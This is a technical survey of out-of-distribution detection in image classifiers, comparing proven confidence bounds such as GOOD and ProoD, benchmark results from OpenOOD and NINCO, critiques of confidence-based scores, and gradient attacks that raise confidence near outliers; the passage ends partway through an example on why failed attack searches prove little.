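# Certified low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs: provable guarantees and empirical detection in neural networks

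## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and what each kind of evidence can show

An image classifier takes a picture and divides 100% of probability among a fixed list of classes. It does this even for a picture of something outside the list, and ordinary training does not prevent one class from getting close to 100%. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to catch such pictures so that a system can pass them to a person or switch to a safe state. Researchers often train the classifier to give nearly equal probabilities on these pictures. They mostly judge detection methods by average scores on test collections, but a smaller body of work proves upper bounds on the probabilities.

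*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) illustrates most of the problem with one photograph of a chimpanzee. The photograph comes from CIFAR-100, and the networks tested on it were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes (six kinds of animal, four kinds of vehicle). CIFAR-10 has no chimpanzee class, so the ideal output is 10% for every class, which is also the lowest value that the largest of ten probabilities can take. An ordinarily trained network gave one class a high probability. A network trained with outlier exposure, which rewards near-uniform probabilities on a large auxiliary set of images, gave every class a low probability. The researchers then changed the picture almost invisibly, altering no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a version on which the outlier-exposure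 network was highly confident. Two other networks kept low confidence when the researchers searched for such changes. For one of them, GOOD80, the researchers also proved that every class gets less than 22.7% on any picture within that distance of the photograph.

### From logits to a decision

For an input x, the last layer of a classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

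$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}$$

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Since they add up to 1, the confidence cannot fall below 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all the logits are equal. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the confidence depends only on the differences between logits. If nine of ten logits are equal and the tenth is higher by t, the confidence is eᵗ/(eᵗ + 9), which is 10% at t = 0, 23% at t = 1 and 94% at t = 5. In this case, a confidence of 22.7% corresponds to a t slightly below 1.

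The in-distribution is the source of inputs that the classifier learned to label, in this case CIFAR-10 photographs. An out-distribution is a source of inputs that belong to none of the classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the change from the first to the second a semantic shift. They distinguish it from a covariate shift, in which the style of the input changes but the label stays the same (a cartoon cat is still a cat). A near out-distribution resembles the training data, such as chimpanzees for a classifier trained on other animals, or letters for one trained on digits. A far out-distribution, such as random noise, is clearly different from the training data.

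A detector gives each input a detection score, accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold, and rejects the rest. Confidence is a common choice of score. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, prefer it because it is easy to interpret and performed no worse than the alternatives in earlier comparisons.

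Li and colleagues' main objection is that low confidence and unfamiliarity are different properties. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. An ambiguous in-distribution photograph, meanwhile, deserves low confidence although nothing about it is unfamiliar. The objection applies to proofs as much as to tests. A proven bound of 22.7% limits the classifier's ten output numbers. It is not an estimate of the chance that the picture lies outside the ten classes, and it is useful for detection only if genuine CIFAR-10 pictures usually get higher confidence.

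### Two error rates and an average

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a ten-class classifier processes 20 in-distribution images, with confidence 99% on ten of them, 90% on five, 70% on four and 40% on one. It also processes four out-of-distribution images, A to D, with confidences of 80%, 40%, 20% and 12%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input gets a more in-distribution-like score than a random out-distribution input, with ties counted as half. The 20 in-distribution images and four out-distribution images form 80 pairs. Image A scores lower than the 15 in-distribution images with 90% or more. Image B scores lower than 19 and ties with one, which counts as 19.5. C and D each score lower than all 20. The total is 74.5 out of 80, an AUROC of 93.1%. An uninformative score gets 50%. In one failure, Li and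 colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training images in the network's internal features. Dogs and cats overlapped in those features, and the AUROC was 53.7%.

AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working detector needs one, usually set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the example, a threshold of 70% does this, since 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs reach it. The false alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected, is then 1 in 20, or 5%. The false acceptance rate, the share of out-distribution inputs accepted at the same threshold, is 1 in 4 because A is accepted, even though the AUROC is 93%.

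The literature uses "false positive rate" for both of these error rates, and a bound on one does not bound the other, so the reader has to check which one a paper means. Meinke and colleagues treat the in-distribution as the positive class, so their false positives are outliers accepted as in-distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, count a reported outlier as a positive, so their false positives are ordinary inputs flagged as outliers.

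### What an attack establishes and what a certificate establishes

The pictures close to the chimpanzee photograph form an l∞ ball, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most a radius ε. For images, the ball is restricted to points whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It contains too many pictures to check one by one. Even if we count only images that an 8-bit file can store, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR photograph can take up to five levels within a radius of 0.01, which gives up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures.

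An attack is an algorithm that searches the ball for a point with high confidence, typically by following the gradient uphill from several starting points. Whatever it finds is really there, so the true maximum is at least that high. If it finds nothing, the true maximum may be low or the search may have been poor. A confidence certificate is a proven upper bound on the confidence at every point of the ball. One way to obtain it is interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits for every unit through the network. The proof holds for points that no search would ever visit, but the bound may be much higher than anything the network actually outputs. Together the two give

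highest confidence found ≤ true maximum ≤ certified bound.

The same logic carries over to AUROC with the order reversed, because higher confidence on outliers means worse separation. The quantity of interest is the worst-case AUROC,

$$P\Big(\mathrm{Conf}(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{Conf}(z')\Big),$$

for a random in-distribution input x and a random out-distribution input z. Meinke and colleagues note that computing it exactly is infeasible. Putting the attacked confidences in place of the maximum gives the adversarial AUROC, which can only be too high. Certified bounds in the same place give the guaranteed AUROC, which can only be too low. Only the outliers move; the in-distribution images remain as they are.

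Here are the four invented outliers again, with results for a ball around each.

| Image | Confidence on the image itself | Highest confidence an attack finds | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| B | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| D | 12% | 15% | 30% |

After the attack, 10, 15, 19 and 20 in-distribution images score above A, B, C and D respectively, which is 64 of 80 pairs, or an adversarial AUROC of 80%. With the certified bounds, the counts are 0, 10, 15 and 20, which is 45 of 80 pairs, or a guaranteed AUROC of 56.3%. The true worst case lies between 56.3% and 80%, which the clean AUROC of 93.1% did not indicate. At the 70% threshold, the worst-case false acceptance rate is at least 50%, because the attack gets A and B accepted, and at most 75%, because the certificates rule out only D.

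Bitterwolf and colleagues report the following results on the real task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 at radius 0.01, for two of the networks in the chimpanzee example.

| Network | Clean AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| GOOD80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The outlier-exposure network's lower bound is zero because the only available bound on each outlier's confidence is 100%, so no pair counts as a success. Its worst-case AUROC lies between 0% and 11%, and that of GOOD80 between 42.3% and 48.2%. Because these ranges do not overlap, GOOD80 is better in the worst case, and no stronger attack could reverse the order. The ranges carry a little sampling error, since the attacks took so much computation that the researchers ran them on only 1,000 images per collection, while they computed the certified bounds on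 the full test sets. GOOD80's better worst case comes with a lower clean score. Its worst-case AUROC is also still below the 50% expected from random guessing, which means that a CIFAR-100 image at the worst point of its ball gets more confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image more often than not.

The chimpanzee was a favourable case. GOOD80's certified upper bound on confidence is 22.7% for that image but averages 64.4% over the CIFAR-100 test images, about the same as the model's average confidence on CIFAR-10 images (64.1%). The bounds are proven for all of the CIFAR-100 test images, but many are too high to tell an outlier from an ordinary input.

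### Four claims under one phrase

"Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

- The test-set claim is that confidence is lower on average over a collection of out-distribution inputs than over in-distribution inputs.
- The ball claim is that confidence stays below a stated bound at every point within a stated distance of a given input.
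- The far-away claim is that confidence tends to 1/K as an input moves off to infinity, for instance along the ray βx as β grows.
- The error-rate claim is that, for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, a decision rule errs with at most a stated probability.

The test-set claim is the usual kind. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), for example, describes confidence-based detection as a comparison between the distributions of confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Guaranteed AUROC averages ball claims over a test set, so it is a proof for the images in that set and an estimate for other images from the same source.

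The error-rate claim requires the least knowledge of the network. Bates and colleagues hold back n in-distribution inputs for calibration, count how many of them score no higher than the new input, add one, and divide by n + 1. If the new input comes from the same distribution, the result is at most t with probability at most t, so rejecting whenever it is 5% or less keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, on average over draws of the calibration data. With the 20 invented in-distribution images as calibration data, C and D each get 1/21, or 4.8%, and the rule rejects them. B gets 2/21 and A gets 6/21, so the rule accepts both. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only in-distribution inputs.

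A good test-set result does not carry over to images near the tested ones, as the outlier-exposure network's fall from 92.4% to 11.0% showed. It also does not carry over to distant inputs. Meinke and colleagues started from CIFAR-100 images and followed 100 straight lines outwards in random directions. Far from the images, even networks that had low confidence on the originals reached nearly maximum confidence. The exceptions were GOOD and their own design, ProoD. Only ProoD comes with a theorem about the limit, since GOOD's certificates cover only balls of finite radius.

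A guarantee far from the training data also doesn't cover nearby inputs. Certified Certain Uncertainty, a method that predates GOOD, provably gives uniform confidence far from the training data. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with a clean AUROC of 93.0%, but attacks within radius 0.01 reduced this to 23.3%. Attacks can therefore raise the method's confidence on inputs near the training data.

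An upper bound on out-distribution confidence has to come with evidence that in-distribution confidence is higher, even when a ball claim and a far-away claim both hold. A classifier that outputs 10% for every class on every input satisfies both claims, because it has the lowest possible confidence in every ball and in every limit. As Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, its AUROC is 50%, because every comparison between a genuine input and an outlier is a tie. A threshold above 10% rejects all inputs, genuine or not, and any other threshold accepts them all.

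A guarantee on a detector's false alarm rate can hold even when the detector misses almost every outlier. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a stress test of a detector called WARDEN, whose certificate bounds the false alarm rate. The attack moved every outlier part of the way towards its nearest in-distribution neighbour in feature space. WARDEN caught 61.5% of the outliers when they were not moved, 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the way, 4.1% at half and 0.4% at three quarters. Over the same range, the average false alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, and the certificate remained correct.

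## Benchmark tests of empirical detectors

Most detection researchers try to establish the test-set claim, and their detectors differ mainly in how they calculate the score. In the formulas below, f₁(x), …, f_K(x) are again the logits, and h(x) is the feature vector, the list of numbers in the layer just before the logits. A higher score always means the input looks more like the training data.

### How detectors calculate a score

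The simplest score is the confidence itself, which papers call the maximum softmax probability. It works if unfamiliar inputs leave the classifier undecided between its classes. ODIN, an early refinement, changes both the input and the logits:

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k \, \text{softmax}_k\big(f(\tilde{x})/T\big)$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 shrinks the differences between them, so the largest probabilities of different inputs are less crowded near 100%. The input x̃ is x after a small step in the direction that raises its largest probability. ODIN relies on this step raising that probability more for in-distribution inputs than for outliers.

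The energy score also uses the overall size of the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log\big(e^{f_1(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}\big)$$

If one of ten logits is 5 and the other nine are 0, the confidence is 94% and the energy score is 5.06. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the confidence at 94% but lowers the energy score to 0.06. The energy score therefore helps detect outliers that produce small logits, even when one logit is well above the others. For the same reason, a confidence certificate, such as the 22.7% bound for the chimpanzee, does not limit the energy score.

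Mahalanobis detection ignores the logits and measures distance in feature space. It needs the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread in each direction:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The assumption is that each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud and that outliers land outside all the clouds. Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about the shape of these clouds. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) describe a version whose score is minus the average distance from h(x) to the k closest feature vectors of the training set.

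Activation-shaping methods edit the feature vector and then calculate the energy score from the result. ReAct replaces each feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), because outliers can produce a few abnormally large features. ASH sets the smaller features to zero and multiplies the rest by eʳ, where r is the sum of all features divided by the sum of those it kept. SCALE multiplies all the features by the same factor. If ASH keeps the larger half of the features, (4, 4, 1, 1) gives r = 10/8 and a factor of 3.5, while (3, 3, 2, 2) gives r = 10/6 and a factor of 5.3. So SCALE helps if in-distribution inputs activate the features more evenly than outliers do.

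Hassan and colleagues' method, Catalyst, goes one step further back, to the grid of values that the network averages to get each feature. It takes one statistic per grid, such as the maximum, caps it, and adds up the results to give a factor γ(x) that multiplies another detector's score. According to a theorem in the paper, the gap between the average scores for in-distribution inputs and outliers does not shrink if the average γ is at least 1 for outliers and at least as large for in-distribution inputs, and γ is uncorrelated with the original score. This does not guarantee better detection, because a γ that equals 2 for every input meets the conditions and doubles the gap but leaves the order of the inputs, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

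All of these methods work on a finished classifier. Outlier exposure changes the training instead, by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all K probabilities equal 1/K, and α sets its weight. With ten classes, its minimum is log 10, or 2.30, and it rises to 4.56 when the output puts 94% on one class and splits the rest equally. The second term applies only to the auxiliary images, so low confidence on any other outlier depends on how similar its features in the network are to theirs.

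### The benchmark procedure

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out a standard procedure. For CIFAR-10, they train a network on the 50,000 training images, keep 1,000 test images for tuning, and calculate scores for the other 9,000 and for two groups of outlier collections. The near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They calculate an AUROC for each collection and report the unweighted mean for each group.

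Tuning and outlier exposure both need outliers, and Zhang and colleagues ensure these share no classes with the test outliers. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), the training and test outliers overlapped, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification for methods that train on outliers.

The larger test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its near outliers come from SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 further categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. Its far outliers come from iNaturalist (plants), a set of textures, and the varied collection OpenImage-O. With so many classes, the labels alone are not enough to decide which collections are near, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors performed. Near outliers on ImageNet are therefore harder to detect partly by definition. The first version instead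 defined near outliers as differing from the training data only in class, and far outliers as also differing visibly in style.

Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their false positive rate (FPR95) is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Hassan and colleagues use FPR95 for the false acceptance rate, the share of outliers wrongly accepted as in-distribution.

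### Scores up to 2026

The OpenOOD v1.5 comparison covers about 40 methods and is still the reference point for newer ones. The table gives its AUROCs, in percent, for some of the methods above, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
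| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | – | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure leads on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues found that it helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the auxiliary ones. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, it had the highest near-OOD AUROC (88.3%), but several methods that use no outlier data beat its far-OOD AUROC of 81.4%. Its ImageNet cells are empty because the researchers could not easily find auxiliary images that did not overlap with the test outliers.

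Scores on far outliers have since improved. In February 2026, Hassan and colleagues reported averages over four collections of far outliers for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 82.8% and a false acceptance rate of 64.8%. SCALE reached 95.3% and 21.9%, and Catalyst combined with ReAct reached 96.2% and 17.0%. The paper's reported 22.25% reduction in false acceptances from SCALE to Catalyst with ReAct is relative; the absolute reduction is 4.9 percentage points. On the near task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, Catalyst's gains over SCALE were marginal.

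Progress on near outliers generally looks slower. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *near ood detection*, a web page that collects published scores, still listed outlier exposure as the best method for CIFAR-10, with the same 94.82% that the OpenOOD v1.5 tests found in 2023. For a 200-class version of ImageNet, the top method was *RankOOD* (2026), a detector based on the ranking of classes, at 85.3%. Outlier exposure scored 84.8% on the near group of that benchmark in 2023. The page can miss results, so it is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

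Vision-language models can also be used to detect outliers. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained on captioned pictures to place an image and its caption close together in one feature space. A detector can embed the class names as text and apply the softmax to an image's similarities to them, with no training on the classes. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP used in this way was much better than a supervised ImageNet classifier on far outliers, but the results on near outliers were unclear. Methods that tune CLIP's text prompts now lead several rankings in Wizwand's *far ood detection*, for example with an AUROC of 98.5% on iNaturalist.

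These models did badly on a harder test with near outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured false acceptance rates on NINCO, a dataset they built. At best, CLIP without further training accepted 67.1% of the outliers. A vision transformer first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K accepted 27.5% when combined with Mahalanobis detection, with an AUROC of 95.0%. Mahalanobis detection had been close to guessing on near outliers with the ResNet-50 in the table, so a method's score also depends on the network. The researchers found no substantial difference in the benefit of the larger training set between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that do not, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from training on the outlier classes.

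### Outliers that contain ImageNet objects

A benchmark's quality depends on its outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet and counted those that show an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some errors occur because categories overlap, as with the Places category "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". Others are incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife.

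The errors limit the AUROC a good detector can reach. Suppose a share q of the supposed outliers is really in-distribution and is scored like other in-distribution images. An otherwise perfect detector separates these images from the other in-distribution images no better than chance, so its AUROC is 1 − q/2. The right-hand column applies this formula to the measured shares.

| Collection | Images with an ImageNet object | AUROC of an otherwise perfect detector |
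|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% |

The errors also penalise better classifiers. One photograph shows a pole beside an empty desert road. A vision transformer recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its high confidence counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence, and got credit for rejecting an outlier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Species, the vision transformer's false acceptance rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with the confidence score and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis detection.

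Hassan and colleagues describe their recent ImageNet test as more challenging than OpenOOD's because it includes Places and four texture categories that OpenOOD leaves out: bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled. ImageNet has classes for bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals. Because AUROC cannot exceed 100%, an average of 96.2% over four collections requires at least 84.7% on Places. If their Places images are the usual ones, that minimum is far above the 70.3% in the table. The detector must then be giving photographs with ImageNet objects clearly lower scores than ordinary ImageNet photographs, which raises its AUROC on this benchmark.

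SSB-hard has a similar effect on the near scores, since it makes up half of the ImageNet near group in OpenOOD v1.5. Averaging its 79.2% with 100% for NINCO gives a ceiling of about 90%. The highest near AUROC in that comparison was 82.2%, for ASH on a network trained with distorted copies of its images, so the room for improvement is smaller than the gap to 100%.

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") contains 5,879 images, which its creators checked by eye and sorted into 64 classes. A later collection, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

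### What an average leaves out

Even when a benchmark's outliers are clean, an average can hide failures on particular classes. The best detector on NINCO, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis detection, accepted 27.5% of outliers on average, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it usually classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of simple synthetic images that any detector should reject. Some otherwise strong detectors failed badly. A ConvNeXt network with Mahalanobis detection accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, but the same network rejected them all when the researchers used plain confidence instead. A covered lens or a broken camera could produce such images, and a test on natural photographs would not reveal this failure.

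Detection scores also depend on which images count as in-distribution. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the in-distribution set, the near-OOD AUROC of plain confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than ten points. The detectors tended to flag familiar objects in an unfamiliar style as out-of-distribution.

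Finally, a benchmark records a detector's score for each photograph but not for slightly altered versions of it, which attackers can use to make many of these detectors fail.

### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues object that low confidence and unfamiliarity are different properties, a problem that better benchmarks would not solve. They extend the objection to distances in feature space, because a classifier's features reflect what helped to separate its own classes, not whether an input came from the training distribution.

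To illustrate the objection, suppose that every input is a single number x. Class A produces values around −2 and class B values around 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and equally common. The exact probability of class B is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ˣ), and we assume that the classifier has learned it without error. Its confidence is 50% at x = 0, 99.97% at x = 2 and practically 100% at x = 10. Values near 10 almost never occur in either class, but values near 0 occur about a quarter as often as values near 2. The confidence score nevertheless has an AUROC of 100% if all the outliers lie at 0 and practically 0% if they all lie at 10. This can happen even with a perfect classifier because its probabilities assume that the input belongs to A or B, which is the assumption an outlier detector has to test.

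Mahalanobis detection would catch the outliers at 10, where its score is −64, but only because x itself is the feature. A trained network may have discarded the feature that distinguishes outliers. In the experiment with dogs as outliers, the network classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but the task did not require it to tell cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues tested whether logit-based scores could separate ImageNet-OOD from real in-distribution ImageNet photographs that fit several labels and therefore deserve low confidence. The AUROC was only about 60%. The same kind of score did no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that many of the striped pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so this second result is weaker evidence than it looks.

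Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution images and outliers to find out how much the features could reveal at best. They call its remaining error irreducible. Even for the largest model they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. But a linear classifier does not give a true upper limit on how well outliers can be detected from the features. In the example with outliers at 0, half of the in-distribution values lie on each side, so a linear classifier has an AUROC of 50%, while plain confidence reaches 100%. The error is better read as an estimate of what is missing from the features. Separately, Li and colleagues found that Mahalanobis detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average when they kept only the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed the test outliers to find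 those directions, and the best choice for one collection of outliers made results worse on others.

The usual remedies have similar limits. An extra class for "anything else" works for outliers that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, and it detected bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy on images of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style by more than ten percentage points, because it trains the network to give low confidence on a wide range of images.

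Modelling the density of the training data directly does not remove the problem either. Suppose the in-distribution is normal with mean 0, the out-distribution is normal with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by their density under the correct in-distribution model gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes the model fit the data terribly, but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because smaller values then score higher.

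### The case for empirical detectors

The critique shows that these scores can fail for reasons that better training would not fix, but not that they usually fail. A detector needs a score that tends to be lower for the outliers it encounters, and a score can do this while measuring something other than whether an input is an outlier. Confidence is an excellent detector of outliers that fall between the classes, as at x = 0 in the example. On NINCO, whose outliers are difficult and were checked one by one, a detector designed without any outliers to train on reached an AUROC of 95.0%. This is better than one would expect if the critique fully explained how these scores perform. The same kind of network and score reached 86.5% without the larger pretraining set, so better features do help, and Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection.

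They recommend instead estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on what the other distribution looks like, as the density example also shows. Every detector therefore makes some assumption about outliers, and impossibility results show that no detector can learn to detect all of them. A benchmark's assumption is at least explicit, because its outliers are a list of images that anyone can inspect and correct.

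A measured error rate is enough for some users. Someone who sorts wildlife photographs can collect pictures of species missing from the classifier's list, measure what fraction the detector accepts, and expect a similar rate on new pictures from the same cameras. Most of the detectors need no retraining, and Catalyst adds less than 0.01% to the computation of a ResNet-50. The measured rate is no longer a reliable guide when the cameras or the species change, or when someone chooses pictures to fool the detector.

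## Attack tests near out-distribution inputs

An adversarial AUROC is only as reliable as the search for high confidence around each outlier. Most searches use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{Conf}(x_t))\big)$$

The gradient ∇Conf has one entry for each pixel value, which is positive if raising that value raises the confidence. The search moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the confidence. The operation Π then moves any value outside the ball or the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest permitted value.

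Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in confidence. Suppose a ten-class network has equal logits on some outlier, so its confidence is 10%, and one logit weights each of the 3,072 pixel values by +0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises that logit by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3.07 and the confidence to 71%. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, so the logit typically moves by about 0.06 and the confidence stays below 11%. A detector that works well on random noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

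### Changing outliers or changing familiar images

An attacker may perturb an outlier so that the detector accepts it. An attacker may also perturb an in-distribution image, either to lower the classifier's confidence and cause a false alarm or to have the image misclassified, possibly without an alarm. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that leading detectors could fail catastrophically under attacks on either kind of input. It proposes ALOE, which trains the classifier on perturbed versions of both in-distribution images and auxiliary outliers.

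Researchers disagree about whether a detector should have to withstand attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Meinke and colleagues attack only the out-of-distribution images. They argue that an imperceptible change should never make a detector accept an outlier as familiar, but that a familiar image with a highly atypical perturbation is arguably out-of-distribution, so rejecting it may be correct. They also want to avoid the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robustness on in-distribution images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a small perturbation doesn't change what the image shows, so it shouldn't change the detector's decision.

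Which images a test should change depends on the threat. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter changes outliers, while one who wants to flood human reviewers with false alarms changes ordinary pictures. If an attacker can change both kinds, the two sets of scores move towards each other, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that this effectively doubles the perturbation budget. An adversarial AUROC from such a test is therefore not comparable with one from a test that changes only outliers.

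In either case, the attack has to target the detection score. The original tests of OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, attacked only its class predictions. On CIFAR-10, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured a detection AUROC of 81.3% when they attacked OSAD's class predictions and 54.4% when they attacked its detection score. The classifier's accuracy was 41.9% under the first attack and 77.7% under the second, so neither attack can replace the other.

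### Outlier exposure and ACET

Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran their attacks at radius 0.01, which changed only the outliers, on other outlier collections and other networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack, in percent. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 → 13.0 | 87.7 → 10.6 | 90.8 → 56.4 |
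| Outlier exposure | 92.4 → 11.0 | 97.6 → 3.7 | 98.7 → 75.7 |
| CEDA | 91.8 → 31.9 | 97.9 → 25.7 | 97.3 → 70.5 |
| ACET | 90.7 → 74.5 | 96.6 → 88.0 | 99.7 → 98.9 |

Outlier exposure improved the clean AUROC on CIFAR-100 by eight points over ordinary training, but the attacked AUROC was slightly worse. House numbers look much less like animals and vehicles than CIFAR-100 images do, so its clean AUROC was higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-100. Its attacked AUROC was nevertheless lower on SVHN, which shows that outliers that are easy to detect are not necessarily hard to disguise.

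CEDA is a close relative of outlier exposure that penalises the logarithm of the confidence on auxiliary outliers. ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training) applies the penalty at the worst point of each outlier's ball:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|\hat{x}-x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\hat{x})\Big]$$

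The formula has the same structure as the outlier-exposure loss, with κ as the weight and 𝓛_out as the penalty on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues approximated the maximum by running 40 PGD steps on every training outlier and using the worst image found. This makes training slow, and Meinke and colleagues later called it computationally infeasible at ImageNet's resolution.

ACET clearly helped in these tests, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 90.7% for outlier exposure. It helped less on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, where its AUROC fell from 95.9% to 61.5% with letters as outliers and a much larger radius of 0.3. ACET's training also penalises high confidence only at the points its own search finds, so confidence elsewhere in the ball can still be high.

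### Why a failed search proves little

These networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is flat for negative z. If every unit in some layer receives a negative input, small changes to the image don't affect the output, so the gradient is exactly zero and the PGD step leaves the image unchanged.

A simple example is a ten-class network in which only one pixel matters. Its value x is 0.5 in the original image, one logit equals 1,000 × max(0, x − 0.505), and the other nine are zero. At x = 0.5, the confidence is 10% and the gradient is zero, so a search from the original image stops immediately and returns 10%. But the ball of radius 0.01 includes x = 0.51, where the logit is 5 and the confidence is 94%. A random starting point has x above 0.505, where the gradient is nonzero, with probability 1/4, and at least one of five random starts does with probability 76%. If the confidence rose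 only when ten such pixels were all above 0.505, the probability that a single random start met this condition would be about one in a million.

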